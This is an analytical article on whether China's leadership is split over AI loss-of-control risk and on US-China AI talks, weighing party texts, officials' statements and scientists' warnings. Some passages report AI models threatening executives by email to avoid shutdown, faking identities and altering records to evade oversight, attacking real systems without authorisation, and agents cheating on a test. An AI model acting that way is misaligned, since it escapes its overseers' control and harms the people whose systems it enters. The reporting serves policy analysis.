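# Divisions over AI Safety in China's Elite, and US-China Talks on AI Risk

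## The claim that China's elite is split, and what a reader needs to judge it

Researchers and officials in both China and the United States disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) may become. The gravest danger they debate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Americans argue about this largely in the open. The Chinese debate is harder to follow because China is a one-party state whose leaders seldom contradict each other in public. Outsiders have to piece it together from party documents, advisers' speeches, what ministries do, and the recollections of people who attended closed meetings. The two governments have also discussed AI risk with each other since 2023, with long gaps between talks.

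### The Economist's claim and its sourcing

The claim that China's elite is split comes from *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, a British weekly. The elite here means party leaders, ministers and senior officials, along with the scientists, think-tank scholars and company heads who advise them. The Economist called one side "accelerationists", meaning people who put fast AI development ahead of precaution. Its examples were Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AI with general, human-like abilities; the science minister, Yin Hejun; and some economic policymakers. It called the other side "doomers", a journalists' label for people who think unchecked AI could destroy humanity. It named several scientists in this group who had access to the party, most prominently the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and judged that the group was gaining influence.

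The article was aimed at an argument made by some people in the West, that their own countries cannot risk slowing down because Chinese developers face no serious restraint and nobody in Beijing wants any. That argument is somewhat weaker if powerful people in China do want restraint.

The Economist also reported that Americans and Chinese had been meeting quietly. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned China's leader Xi Jinping about catastrophic AI risks in July 2023. Afterwards, American technology executives and former officials met informally with Chinese counterparts in what became known as the Kissinger Dialogues. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track 2, meaning that the participants do not speak for their governments. If serving officials also sit in, the talks are called Track 1.5. Track 1 talks are official meetings between serving officials who do speak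 for their governments. The article mentioned one that was then upcoming, a visit to Beijing by Jake Sullivan, America's national security adviser at the time. The distinction matters for evidence because a retired official can suggest an idea that no government has approved or has to answer for.

A reader can check much of the article. Yin made his case in writing. In July 2024, weeks before the article was published, Yao and the official in charge of drafting a national AI law made the remarks that The Economist attributes to them. The report of that month's party plenum is public, and the article quotes a study guide for party cadres.

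Other statements have no stated source. The Economist did not explain how it knew about the Kissinger Dialogues. It also did not say who told it that most of China's security officials see falling behind America as the bigger risk, or why it attributed the AI law's disappearance from the 2024 work agenda to disputes between ministries. It wrote that Xi "is said to have" edited the study guide himself, but not who said so. Journalists have good reason to protect informants in Beijing, so the missing sources do not count against the claims. The public material shows that some people warned of risks and others pressed for speed, but the claims that the two groups were fighting over policy, and that the fight stopped a law, rest mostly on the unsourced statements.

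The only outside expert the article quotes is Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think-tank in Washington, and his quote is about whether China would set up an AI safety institute. In the same week, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. That describes a government with mixed motives rather than two factions.

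### Who makes AI policy

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the state, and Xi heads the party as general secretary. Under him, the Politburo decides major policy. It has about two dozen members, with a seven-member Standing Committee at its core. The Central Committee, which has roughly two hundred full members, meets about once a year in sessions called plenums to approve documents that set the long-term direction. The State Council, the government's cabinet, issued the 2017 national AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan, which is meant to spread AI through the economy.

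Ministries and agencies below that level write almost all of the actual rules. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide he wrote after the Beijing summit of May 2026, sorts out their roles. The ones that matter most are these:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has been the lead author and enforcer of binding AI rules.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the AI+ plan.
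- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on where the science is heading and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial uses of AI, and institutes under it set standards and test products.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China in international AI talks, with its arms control department as coordinator.
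- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

A Chinese agency's formal rank is a poor guide to its influence. The internet regulator, for example, is also the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The foreign ministry takes part in talks with the Americans but cannot give orders to the planners, the regulator or the army.

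Advisers have no formal power in this structure, but they can influence policy. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the terms and requirements in China's AI regulations to their origins and found that academics, bureaucrats and journalists had shaped them. Advisers sometimes address the top leaders directly. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

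In early June, the industry ministry's leadership met to turn Xi's instructions from the April session into a plan for building AI into industry, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*. Yet Xi had also warned at a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Singer and Sheehan (2025) treat this warning as a sign of rising concern in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. A reader could see the government as hurried or cautious, depending on which of these events they started from.

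### Why disagreement at the top rarely shows

Outsiders don't know what Politburo members said to each other in that session. The most extensive public account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, as DigiChina's *Forum* pointed out. The same was true of the first such session, in 2018. The party doesn't publish minutes or votes, and an official who disagrees with the party line has little reason to say so where foreigners could read it.

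Even the division of responsibilities is partly hidden. The leadership gave the planning commission its coordinating role after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but never announced the decision, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. He warns that turf wars in Beijing are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of his guide are informed speculation. He also notes that the Chinese people best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, and that powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to do so. If he is right, foreigners hear from a skewed sample. It may over-represent people who share Western worries about AI, since they are the ones who attend Western conferences.

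Disputes below the top leadership are sometimes public. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars then held roundtables and published suggested changes, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July 2023 version adopted many of the suggestions. This shows that the system allows open dispute over a published draft. But the dispute was about the burden on companies, so it is little evidence of what anyone in the Politburo thinks about loss of control of AI.

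Talks with foreign governments leave a thin record too. Each side usually publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and chooses what to include. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result. Washington had not issued a parallel statement by mid-2026, when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned talks.

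The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies, so a translator into English has to choose one or give both. Sheehan gives both in the name of one new standards group, the "AI Safety/Security Working Group". For most of the past five years, the internet regulator cared chiefly about "content security", which meant keeping AI from undermining political censorship. It has widened its attention to risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks only in the last two years or so. Yin used the same vocabulary to argue for faster progress, writing that development was China's greatest source of security. An official can therefore argue for speed in the name of *anquan*. If a party text mentions AI *anquan* more often than its predecessor did, that may reflect fear of losing control of AI, of foreign spies, or of chatbots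 that discuss Tiananmen.

### Four questions inside the word "split"

People can differ over AI risk in several ways, and The Economist's two camps run them together. It is more useful to ask separately:

1. Is loss of control a real risk?
2. Should the state regulate for it now?
3. Should developers slow down?
4. Should China work with the United States on the problem?

Gao Wen, for example, takes loss-of-control risks seriously enough to want rules for them, but he rejects a slowdown. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. In December 2026 he spoke at a forum in Hong Kong, days after the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had published essays about the pace of AI development. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post's coverage, reports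 that he told the audience "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold AI back because of "one concern or another". In the same remarks, Gao said that restrictions should apply to systems able to exceed their original design limits or change their own goals, which in effect means systems that pose loss-of-control risks.

Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao and the other panellists saw room for joint safety work with Washington. Gao's view of the danger would put him near the doomers, but his view of how fast AI should be developed would put him with the accelerationists. The same is true of the panel's moderator, Xue Lan, whom The Economist had listed in 2024 among those who think AI may threaten the human race. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına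 karşı çıktı* reports that Xue said in Hong Kong that AI systems had already begun to improve themselves, but that he preferred monitoring the models to slowing them down.

The government's own statements in 2026 were similarly mixed. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a business audience in Dalian that there were "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and that governance had to keep up, as AFP reported in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). In September, the foreign ministry dismissed a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

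The September answer should be read as a response to the terms of the proposal as well as to the danger. Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown and, in the same essay, asked Washington to keep its export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, or remote access to them. Chinese AI has faced such controls since October 2022. Their early effect was modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody knew that at the time. A call to slow down can therefore look like an attempt to lock in America's lead. Experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, took this view and said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The analyst Lian Jye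 Su made a narrower claim to The Guardian, that China would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms. Enikos' *Κίνα*, which relays that interview, adds that China published a new edition of its AI safety framework in the same week and listed the possibility of self-improving systems among its risks. A Chinese refusal to slow down may thus be an objection to the terms, so by itself it is weak evidence about what the speaker believes AI can do.

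### Three ways to read the same evidence

In The Economist's reading, two opposed camps hold different beliefs about AI, each tries to win over Xi, and policy follows whichever is ahead. If this is right, the same people should keep opposing each other on the same question over time, and some part of policy should depend on who wins.

Two camps seem too few to describe these divisions. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of Chinese critics who object mainly to wasteful duplication between provinces, lost jobs and hype, rather than to the risk of losing control of AI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that if every province rushed into AI, the result would be overcapacity and bad debts. Zhu, whom The Economist presents as the leading accelerationist, appears in Fu's article as a sceptic because he thinks enthusiasm for large language models,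 the technology behind chatbots, has pushed basic research aside. The article also includes Yao, who warns of existential risk. Critics who worry that AI will disappoint could end up supporting the same restriction as those who worry that it will become too capable.

The apparent camps may instead be mostly a division of labour. Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders so that no single chain of command controls it. Cai Qi oversees the internet regulator and has a role in state security. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science and economic planning, and another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, for industry. On this view, a science minister who calls for faster progress is doing his job, and his personal opinion of existential risk has little to do with it. Agencies would still compete,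 sometimes bitterly, but over budgets and who leads on AI. A reader can test this by checking whether new officeholders express the same opinions as their predecessors. The explanation fits professors less well, since they have no ministry to defend, and they make up most of The Economist's worried camp.

Singer and Sheehan offer a third reading, in which a single leadership loosens the rules in pursuit of growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. From 2017 to early 2020, China invested heavily and regulated little. From 2020 it cracked down on technology companies, at a time when Chinese firms dominated facial recognition and the economy was growing strongly, by 8.4 percent in 2021. Regulators eased off after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind in generative AI and growth dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022. The lead agency changed with each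 shift, from the science ministry to the internet regulator, and then to the internet regulator alongside the planning commission.

This account explains a lot with few assumptions, but it has two limits. First, the "control" that rises and falls in it is mostly control over information and companies, so the cycle does not show that anyone's view of the risk of losing control of AI has changed. Second, the two forces driving the cycle have diverged since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, with confidence in Chinese AI high and the economy weak. Singer and Sheehan themselves say this has made Beijing harder to predict.

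These readings can each be partly true. Agencies may argue according to their remits, some individuals may be sincerely frightened, and Xi may shift his support among them as the economy and the technology change. The Economist concedes that the decision depends on what he thinks.

The readings differ over particular events, most clearly the delay of China's AI law. The Economist blamed the delay on disagreement between the ministries. Singer and Sheehan place it within a general turn towards growth, which could explain the delay without a deadlock if the leadership had decided the law could wait. Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on the law. If one camp had been blocking the law, there should be some sign of that camp losing ground or striking a bargain, whereas a change in the leadership's priorities would be enough to explain the faster work if the leadership had merely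 put the law off.

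## What party and government texts say

If the leadership's priorities have changed, party and government texts on AI should show some sign of it. Many have been published since July 2024, and some of the warnings have become blunter. But the texts differ a lot in authority, so an outsider needs a way to weigh a Central Committee resolution against a newspaper editorial.

There is no official ranking. In practice most specialists would put the relevant kinds of text in roughly this order, starting with the most authoritative:

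1. A Central Committee resolution. Drafters consult within the party for months, the committee approves the text, and ministries then have to show how they are carrying it out.
2. A speech or instruction by Xi. Officials treat his wording as binding even when it is vague. A full text is worth more than a press summary, because whoever edits the summary decides what to leave out.
3. An article in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theory journal. If Xi signs it, it counts as a speech of his. An article by anyone else is better evidence of what the party will tolerate than of what it has decided.
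4. A minister's signed essay, which commits one ministry.
5. A foreign ministry spokesperson's answer. This is an official position, but it usually responds to whatever a journalist asked that day, and its main audience is foreign.
6. An article in a state newspaper. The People's Daily is the party's own paper and its main commentaries carry real weight. The Global Times and the English-language China Daily have more freedom to be rude.

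A text's rank matters because officials have to act on what comes from above them. A clause in a resolution can justify a new regulator or budget, while nobody has to act on a Global Times editorial. The most authoritative texts also tend to be the vaguest, which makes them harder for outsiders to interpret.

### The 2024 plenum and one ambiguous clause

The Central Committee's third plenum, in July 2024, adopted a long resolution on reform with one short clause about AI risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, translate the clause as a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Their translation appeared in a 2025 forum by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The Chinese is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish", "artificial intelligence", *anquan*, "supervision", "system". The grammar does not show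 whether *anquan* means safety or security here.

If the word means "safety", the clause calls for a system that checks whether AI products are dangerous in themselves, much as a drug regulator checks medicines. The Economist read it this way, as a reference to AI's potential to endanger people. The surrounding passage supports this reading because it is about public safety and also covers natural disasters, food, medicines and biological hazards.

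The word could also mean security. The clause shares a sentence with a call to strengthen cybersecurity, where no translator would render the same Chinese word, *anquan*, as "safety". The passage also belongs to a chapter on national security. On this reading, the Central Committee wanted more of what the internet regulator already did, such as policing banned content, data leaks and hostile foreign software.

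One reading of the clause would require engineers who can test a model for dangerous behaviour before its release, while the other would require censors and counter-intelligence officers. An official could have approved the clause with either in mind. This ambiguity may have made it easier to agree on, though nobody outside the drafting group can know.

Colville points out in *How China Sees AI Safety* that terms such as AI safety and AI security are vague everywhere, and adds that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from other countries'. Translation can also make an unchanged Chinese phrase look like a change in policy. At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in 2018, the leaders asked for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控, and Xi repeated the phrase at the second, in 2025. DigiChina translated the 2018 phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while Wagner and Zhou write "safe, reliable,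 and controllable" for both sessions. Someone who compared the older translation with a newer one could conclude that Beijing had moved from worrying about security to worrying about safety.

After a plenum, the party also issues study materials that explain the resolution to its cadres. The guide that The Economist quoted goes well beyond the resolution. It tells cadres to give up growth that sacrifices safety, to keep AI controllable because the fate of mankind depends on it, and to regulate before harm occurs. How much the guide matters depends largely on who wrote it. The Economist says Xi edited it himself but gives no source, so the claim should be treated as unconfirmed.

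Xi could plausibly have gone through the guide's passage on AI, since he told the plenum that he headed the group that drafted the resolution. But the resolution covers all of economic and social reform, and the guide is a separate book, so leading the drafting doesn't show that he reviewed the passage. If he did, the guide deserves nearly the weight of a speech by him. It is safer to assume he didn't, and to treat the guide as officials' commentary on the resolution and the stronger wording as theirs.

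### Xi's own words in 2025 and 2026

The April 2025 study session is stronger evidence, because the words come from an official summary of what Xi said. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. According to Wagner and Zhou, the leadership had never called AI risks unprecedented before. The summary also had a whole paragraph on safety, which often gets a sentence or two in documents at this level. In it, Xi asked for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response". Paul Triolo of Asia Society said in the same DigiChina forum that Xi uses these sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, so officials would have taken the paragraph as a request for work.

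It is much less clear what risks he had in mind. Xi named no technology and described no scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the summary matched earlier party statements, despite the developments in AI since then. The summary didn't mention large language models or human-level AI, and the scientist who lectured the Politburo came from an older branch of the field. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the most extreme risks, since Chinese standards bodies and security experts had started to mention them. They also found forerunners of the monitoring and emergency systems in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan that the government had revised two months earlier. They thought Xi had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction.

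"Controllable" (可控) is as ambiguous as *anquan*. At the same session, Xi called for "independent and controllable" (自主可控) chips and basic software, where the concern is that foreign suppliers could cut China off. In "safe, reliable, and controllable," the word seems to refer to control of the AI itself. Counting how often party texts call for controllable AI is therefore a poor way to measure fear of losing control of it.

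Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is stronger evidence. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think-tank, pointed out in DigiChina's forum on the speech that he gave it in public, whereas outsiders knew his fullest earlier remarks on AI only from summaries of study sessions. She also noted that it contained his first known use of "loss of control" (失控) for AI in particular. He had raised the same danger about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January, and Li Qiang had warned in June about losing control of technology.

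Arcesati thinks the term probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The speech does contain one hint of such concern, where Xi asked officials to take seriously the 内生和衍生 risks of AI. DigiChina's contributors translate the pair as "inherent and secondary", and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* uses "endogenous and derivative". The first term means risks that arise inside the technology, which could include flaws in how a model is designed, and the second means risks that follow from the technology. English readers may take "secondary" to mean less important.

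In ChinaTalk's English version, Xi then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". He had given the Politburo nearly the same list fifteen months earlier. He may have repeated it because he was dissatisfied with progress, or because the phrase had become standard. "Human control" is a broad term. The day before the speech, the party's theory journal published an essay that, on Arcesati's reading, extended the idea to preserving human judgement and human power in general. In this sense, a person who lets a chatbot make all their decisions has lost control even if the chatbot works perfectly.

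Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, found the position of the risk passage more significant than its wording. Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech or in a brief catch-all reference, but Xi gave it a prominent place in this one and had discussed it at some length at a science conference days before. Lu suggested that the dangers of very capable AI no longer looked remote because Chinese models had come close to the best American ones, and that a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries. She did not claim to know whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and the speech doesn't show which, since Xi would have had reason to say much the same thing in either case.

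### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed essay on AI on 13 September 2026, in a magazine run by the internet regulator. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) called it the most detailed and most senior account yet of how Beijing sees the technology's security risks. Chen started with eight points from Xi's statements, as ministers do. The English version by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, has innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement". Chen then set out six risks, which Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* gives in order:

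1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the system.
2. Cyberattacks. AI makes it cheap to find and exploit flaws in software, which puts critical infrastructure at risk.
3. Spying and leaks. Foreign agencies can gather secrets on a larger scale, and careless Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign AI products.
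4. Monopoly. Countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to technology in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. AI unsettles public order and the ways in which the state manages society.
6. War. Whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking takes the initiative on the battlefield.

Chen's list does not include loss of control. The fifth risk comes closest, because it covers opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. In the Chinese text, which the financial site JRJ reposted, Chen also discussed a popular open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster" under spying and leaks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. He warned that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions users had given Lobster and that it could leak their data. He did not raise the possibility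 that an agent might do harm on its own initiative.

Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Chen had touched on some of the existential risks. Chen's six headings don't support this, unless threats to the party's rule count as existential. Cowhig mostly translates Chen's *anquan* as "security", which fits the essay, but he needs "safe" where Chen repeats Xi's wish for AI that is beneficial to all humanity.

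*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) concludes that the party worries most about its own hold on the political process. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that Beijing saw AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and was telling foreigners that it would never trade away political security for a safety agreement. This is hard to dispute as a description of Chen's essay, but it goes too far as a description of Beijing. Chen runs a security and intelligence ministry, so one would expect him to write about spies, saboteurs and hostile propaganda whatever he privately thinks about superhuman machines. In the same week, the new edition of China's AI safety framework listed the possibility of self-improving systems, so that worry did exist in the government, even though it wasn't the subject of Chen's essay.

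Chen's remedies included stronger party leadership, a platform for supervising AI risks, better laws and deeper international cooperation. He did not suggest that China scale back its work on AI, and also called for more research on chips and basic software and faster construction of data and computing infrastructure. He saw falling behind as a security risk in itself, which is why his list of risks includes American technology controls, in fourth place.

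### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

An article in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026 came much closer to what Western researchers mean by existential risk. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

The English phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and that repeating this would leave human intelligence far behind. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. *Qiushi*'s term was 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst". 爆发 is used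 for volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of disease or war, while the explosion of a bomb is 爆炸, so *Qiushi*'s term could describe any sudden surge in what AI can do. The term therefore does not by itself show that the journal endorsed Good's theory. The ambiguity affects the journal's warning less, because goals that diverge from human expectations and a threat to human survival are alarming however the surge comes about.

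Matt Sheehan says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet's authority matters as much as the language, because Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao had warned of existential danger years before, but in their own names. Xi has far more authority than the journal, and his known public words on the subject are milder.

As jacquesthibs also records, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and the article does not call for slowing down. Both points seem right, and neither contradicts Sheehan, who was comparing language and outlets. *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that they expected the leadership to object to, so the article shows that the party now regards the idea as respectable. Showing more than that would require higher-ranking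 texts that repeat the wording, or ministries that cite it when they ask for powers and money.

Other authors close to the party had not agreed on a single view. Wang Weiguang, a senior party theorist who heads the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued almost the opposite in the journal *Marxist Philosophy*. He concluded that humanity can create AI "and will surely also be capable of controlling it" (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). Wang reasoned that human thought comes out of social life and practice, which machines lack, and that it keeps developing, so it will be hard for AI to replace human thought entirely. But this doesn't show that humans can control AI, because a system might escape its operators' control without being able to replace human thought.

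Hu Naying took a more empirical line in an October commentary carried in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026). She works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. AI companies had disclosed that some of their most advanced models went beyond their tasks during tests, entered real systems, and in some cases faked identities or altered records to avoid oversight. Her institute found in its own tests that some leading models, under particular conditions, attacked real systems without authorisation. Hu did not think this proved that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some of the tests had run with the usual safeguards switched off, and fetching the answers to a public test is less harmful than breaking into a working system. But she saw a gap between what models could do and what restrained them, and thought there was still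 time to act before the problem spread.

She proposes that developers manage risk during research and testing as well as after release, with stricter rules for more capable models. Highly autonomous models should be tested independently before release, and again whenever they gain tools or permissions. A person should confirm any operation that involves money, important data or production equipment. She also pointed out that telling a model in its instructions not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network. She treats loss of control as an engineering problem, and her commentary is much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers than Chen's essay is. However, it is a signed commentary by a mid-level official at an institute, which puts it low in the ranking.

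Ten days after the *Qiushi* article, Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think-tank tied to the state security apparatus, returned to Chen's themes on the front page of Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper. He wrote that institutions were failing to keep up with technology, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He warned of deepfakes, manipulation of the public, biased algorithms and chain reactions from cyberattacks. He asked for faster legislation and told officials to prepare for the worst case, but he also wanted to use AI to detect threats across the country. If *Qiushi* had just set a new party line on human survival, one might have expected Fu's article to reflect it more clearly.

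### The American calls to slow down, and Beijing's answers

Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, the day before Chen's appeared. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei said he had grown more worried mainly because a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test, and because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement. He proposed a three-step plan that included ways to check companies' compliance. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly said they agreed.

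Amodei wanted companies, the United States and other democracies to coordinate while the chip controls stayed in place, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The foreign ministry responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In an opinion piece discussed on the Trivium podcast, China Daily dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit" by America's technology elite.

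Chen's essay came out in the middle of the argument but was not part of this reply. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found that the essay did not mention the American calls, and found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. The White House also rejected the idea of a slowdown. According to Schaefer, the Trump administration said that America could not slow down because China wasn't slowing down.

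### Whether the warnings and the rejections conflict

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) puts the warnings and the rejection side by side, and they do look odd together. The contrast is sharper in the state newspapers. On 10 September the Global Times reported, under the headline "Doomsday Warning", that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Within days it was attacking Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. China Daily ran a respectful report on Chen's proposals, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the same month as its own attack on Amodei.

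Most of the apparent conflict between the warnings and the rejections arises because they address different questions. The warnings are about whether AI could escape control and whether the state should regulate it, while the rejections are about slowing down and the terms Amodei attached to cooperation. Xi, Chen and *Qiushi* did not propose a slowdown in any of the texts discussed here, so the foreign ministry did not contradict them when it rejected one. Schaefer concludes that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

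Amodei and Hu both think that AI capabilities have advanced faster than the means of keeping them safe. Amodei would close the gap by holding back capabilities until risk prevention can catch up. Hu, like Fu, would close it by speeding up safety work, and her article is headlined with a call for safety capabilities to "keep up with technological progress". Either position is compatible with sincere concern about the danger. They disagree about whether safety work can go fast enough, and about who would lose more from a freeze, since a country that believes it is behind loses more than the country in front.

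The official statements are still in some tension. The foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering", which goes further than objecting to chip controls, and two months later *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, printed a warning about human survival. A spokesperson's remark carries less authority than an article in *Qiushi*, and the spokesperson was answering a foreign executive who had just asked for China to be held back, so the remark is not a reliable guide to Beijing's view of the science. But foreigners who want to discuss loss of control with Chinese officials have reason to wonder which response they will get.

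Better monitoring and faster legislation are reasonable answers to deepfakes, leaks and even badly behaved AI agents, because those harms build up gradually and regulators can learn from early cases. They are a weaker answer to an intelligence explosion, where the worry is that AI will improve faster than people can respond. If *Qiushi*'s warning is correct, refusing to slow down makes sense only if the safeguards will be ready first, or if slowing down unilaterally would leave China exposed to an intelligence explosion elsewhere.

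## What scientists, advisers and company heads say in public

Well-known Chinese scientists were warning in their own names about human extinction more than three years before *Qiushi* printed the idea. Their statements carry less authority than a party text but are easier to interpret, because a professor's speech has one author and readers can compare it with what he said earlier or to other audiences. Many of these scientists advise the government, so their opinions may reach the people who write the party's texts.

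### The scientists who warn

Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI, has the highest standing among them. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. In July 2024 he said that AI posed a greater existential risk to people than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist. Fu reports that in June 2025 Yao described an AI model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to stop them from shutting it down. His source may have been tests that the American company Anthropic had published in the preceding weeks, which closely resemble his account. In those tests, AI models tried to blackmail staff at an invented company.

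Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024. The Economist says the letter praised Yao's work on AI, and lists it among the clues to Xi's view of the danger. The letter is weak evidence of that view, because it marked twenty years since Yao returned from the United States to teach, and the version in state media was mostly about educating scientists. Xi could admire Yao's teaching without sharing his fears. The letter probably gave Yao some protection, though. He made his comparison with nuclear and biological weapons a month after receiving it, and an official would hesitate to tell someone Xi had just honoured to keep quiet.

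Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further than Yao in explaining why AI might be dangerous. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that, in the long term, "we haven't given superintelligence" any practical reason to protect human beings. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements published by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. According to The Economist, Zeng also believes that AI with general, human-like abilities will eventually see humans as humans see ants. On this view, AI could harm people without being hostile to them, just as people building a house can kill ants without hating them.

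MIRI notes that the Global Times printed Zeng's text the day after he spoke. Three years later the newspaper attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, but since it had printed Zeng's text, it probably did not object to talk of extinction as such.

Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan use less graphic language, but The Economist says both think AI may threaten the human race. Zhang was president of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, before he moved to Tsinghua. Xue is a public policy scholar who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, which gives him the most formal route into government of the four. He also wants Chinese AI to do better. Fu notes that in 2021 Xue complained that universities and companies all praised cooperation in training engineers but couldn't make it work. In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, Yao, Zhang, Xue and their Chinese and Western co-authors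 asked governments to regulate the most advanced AI.

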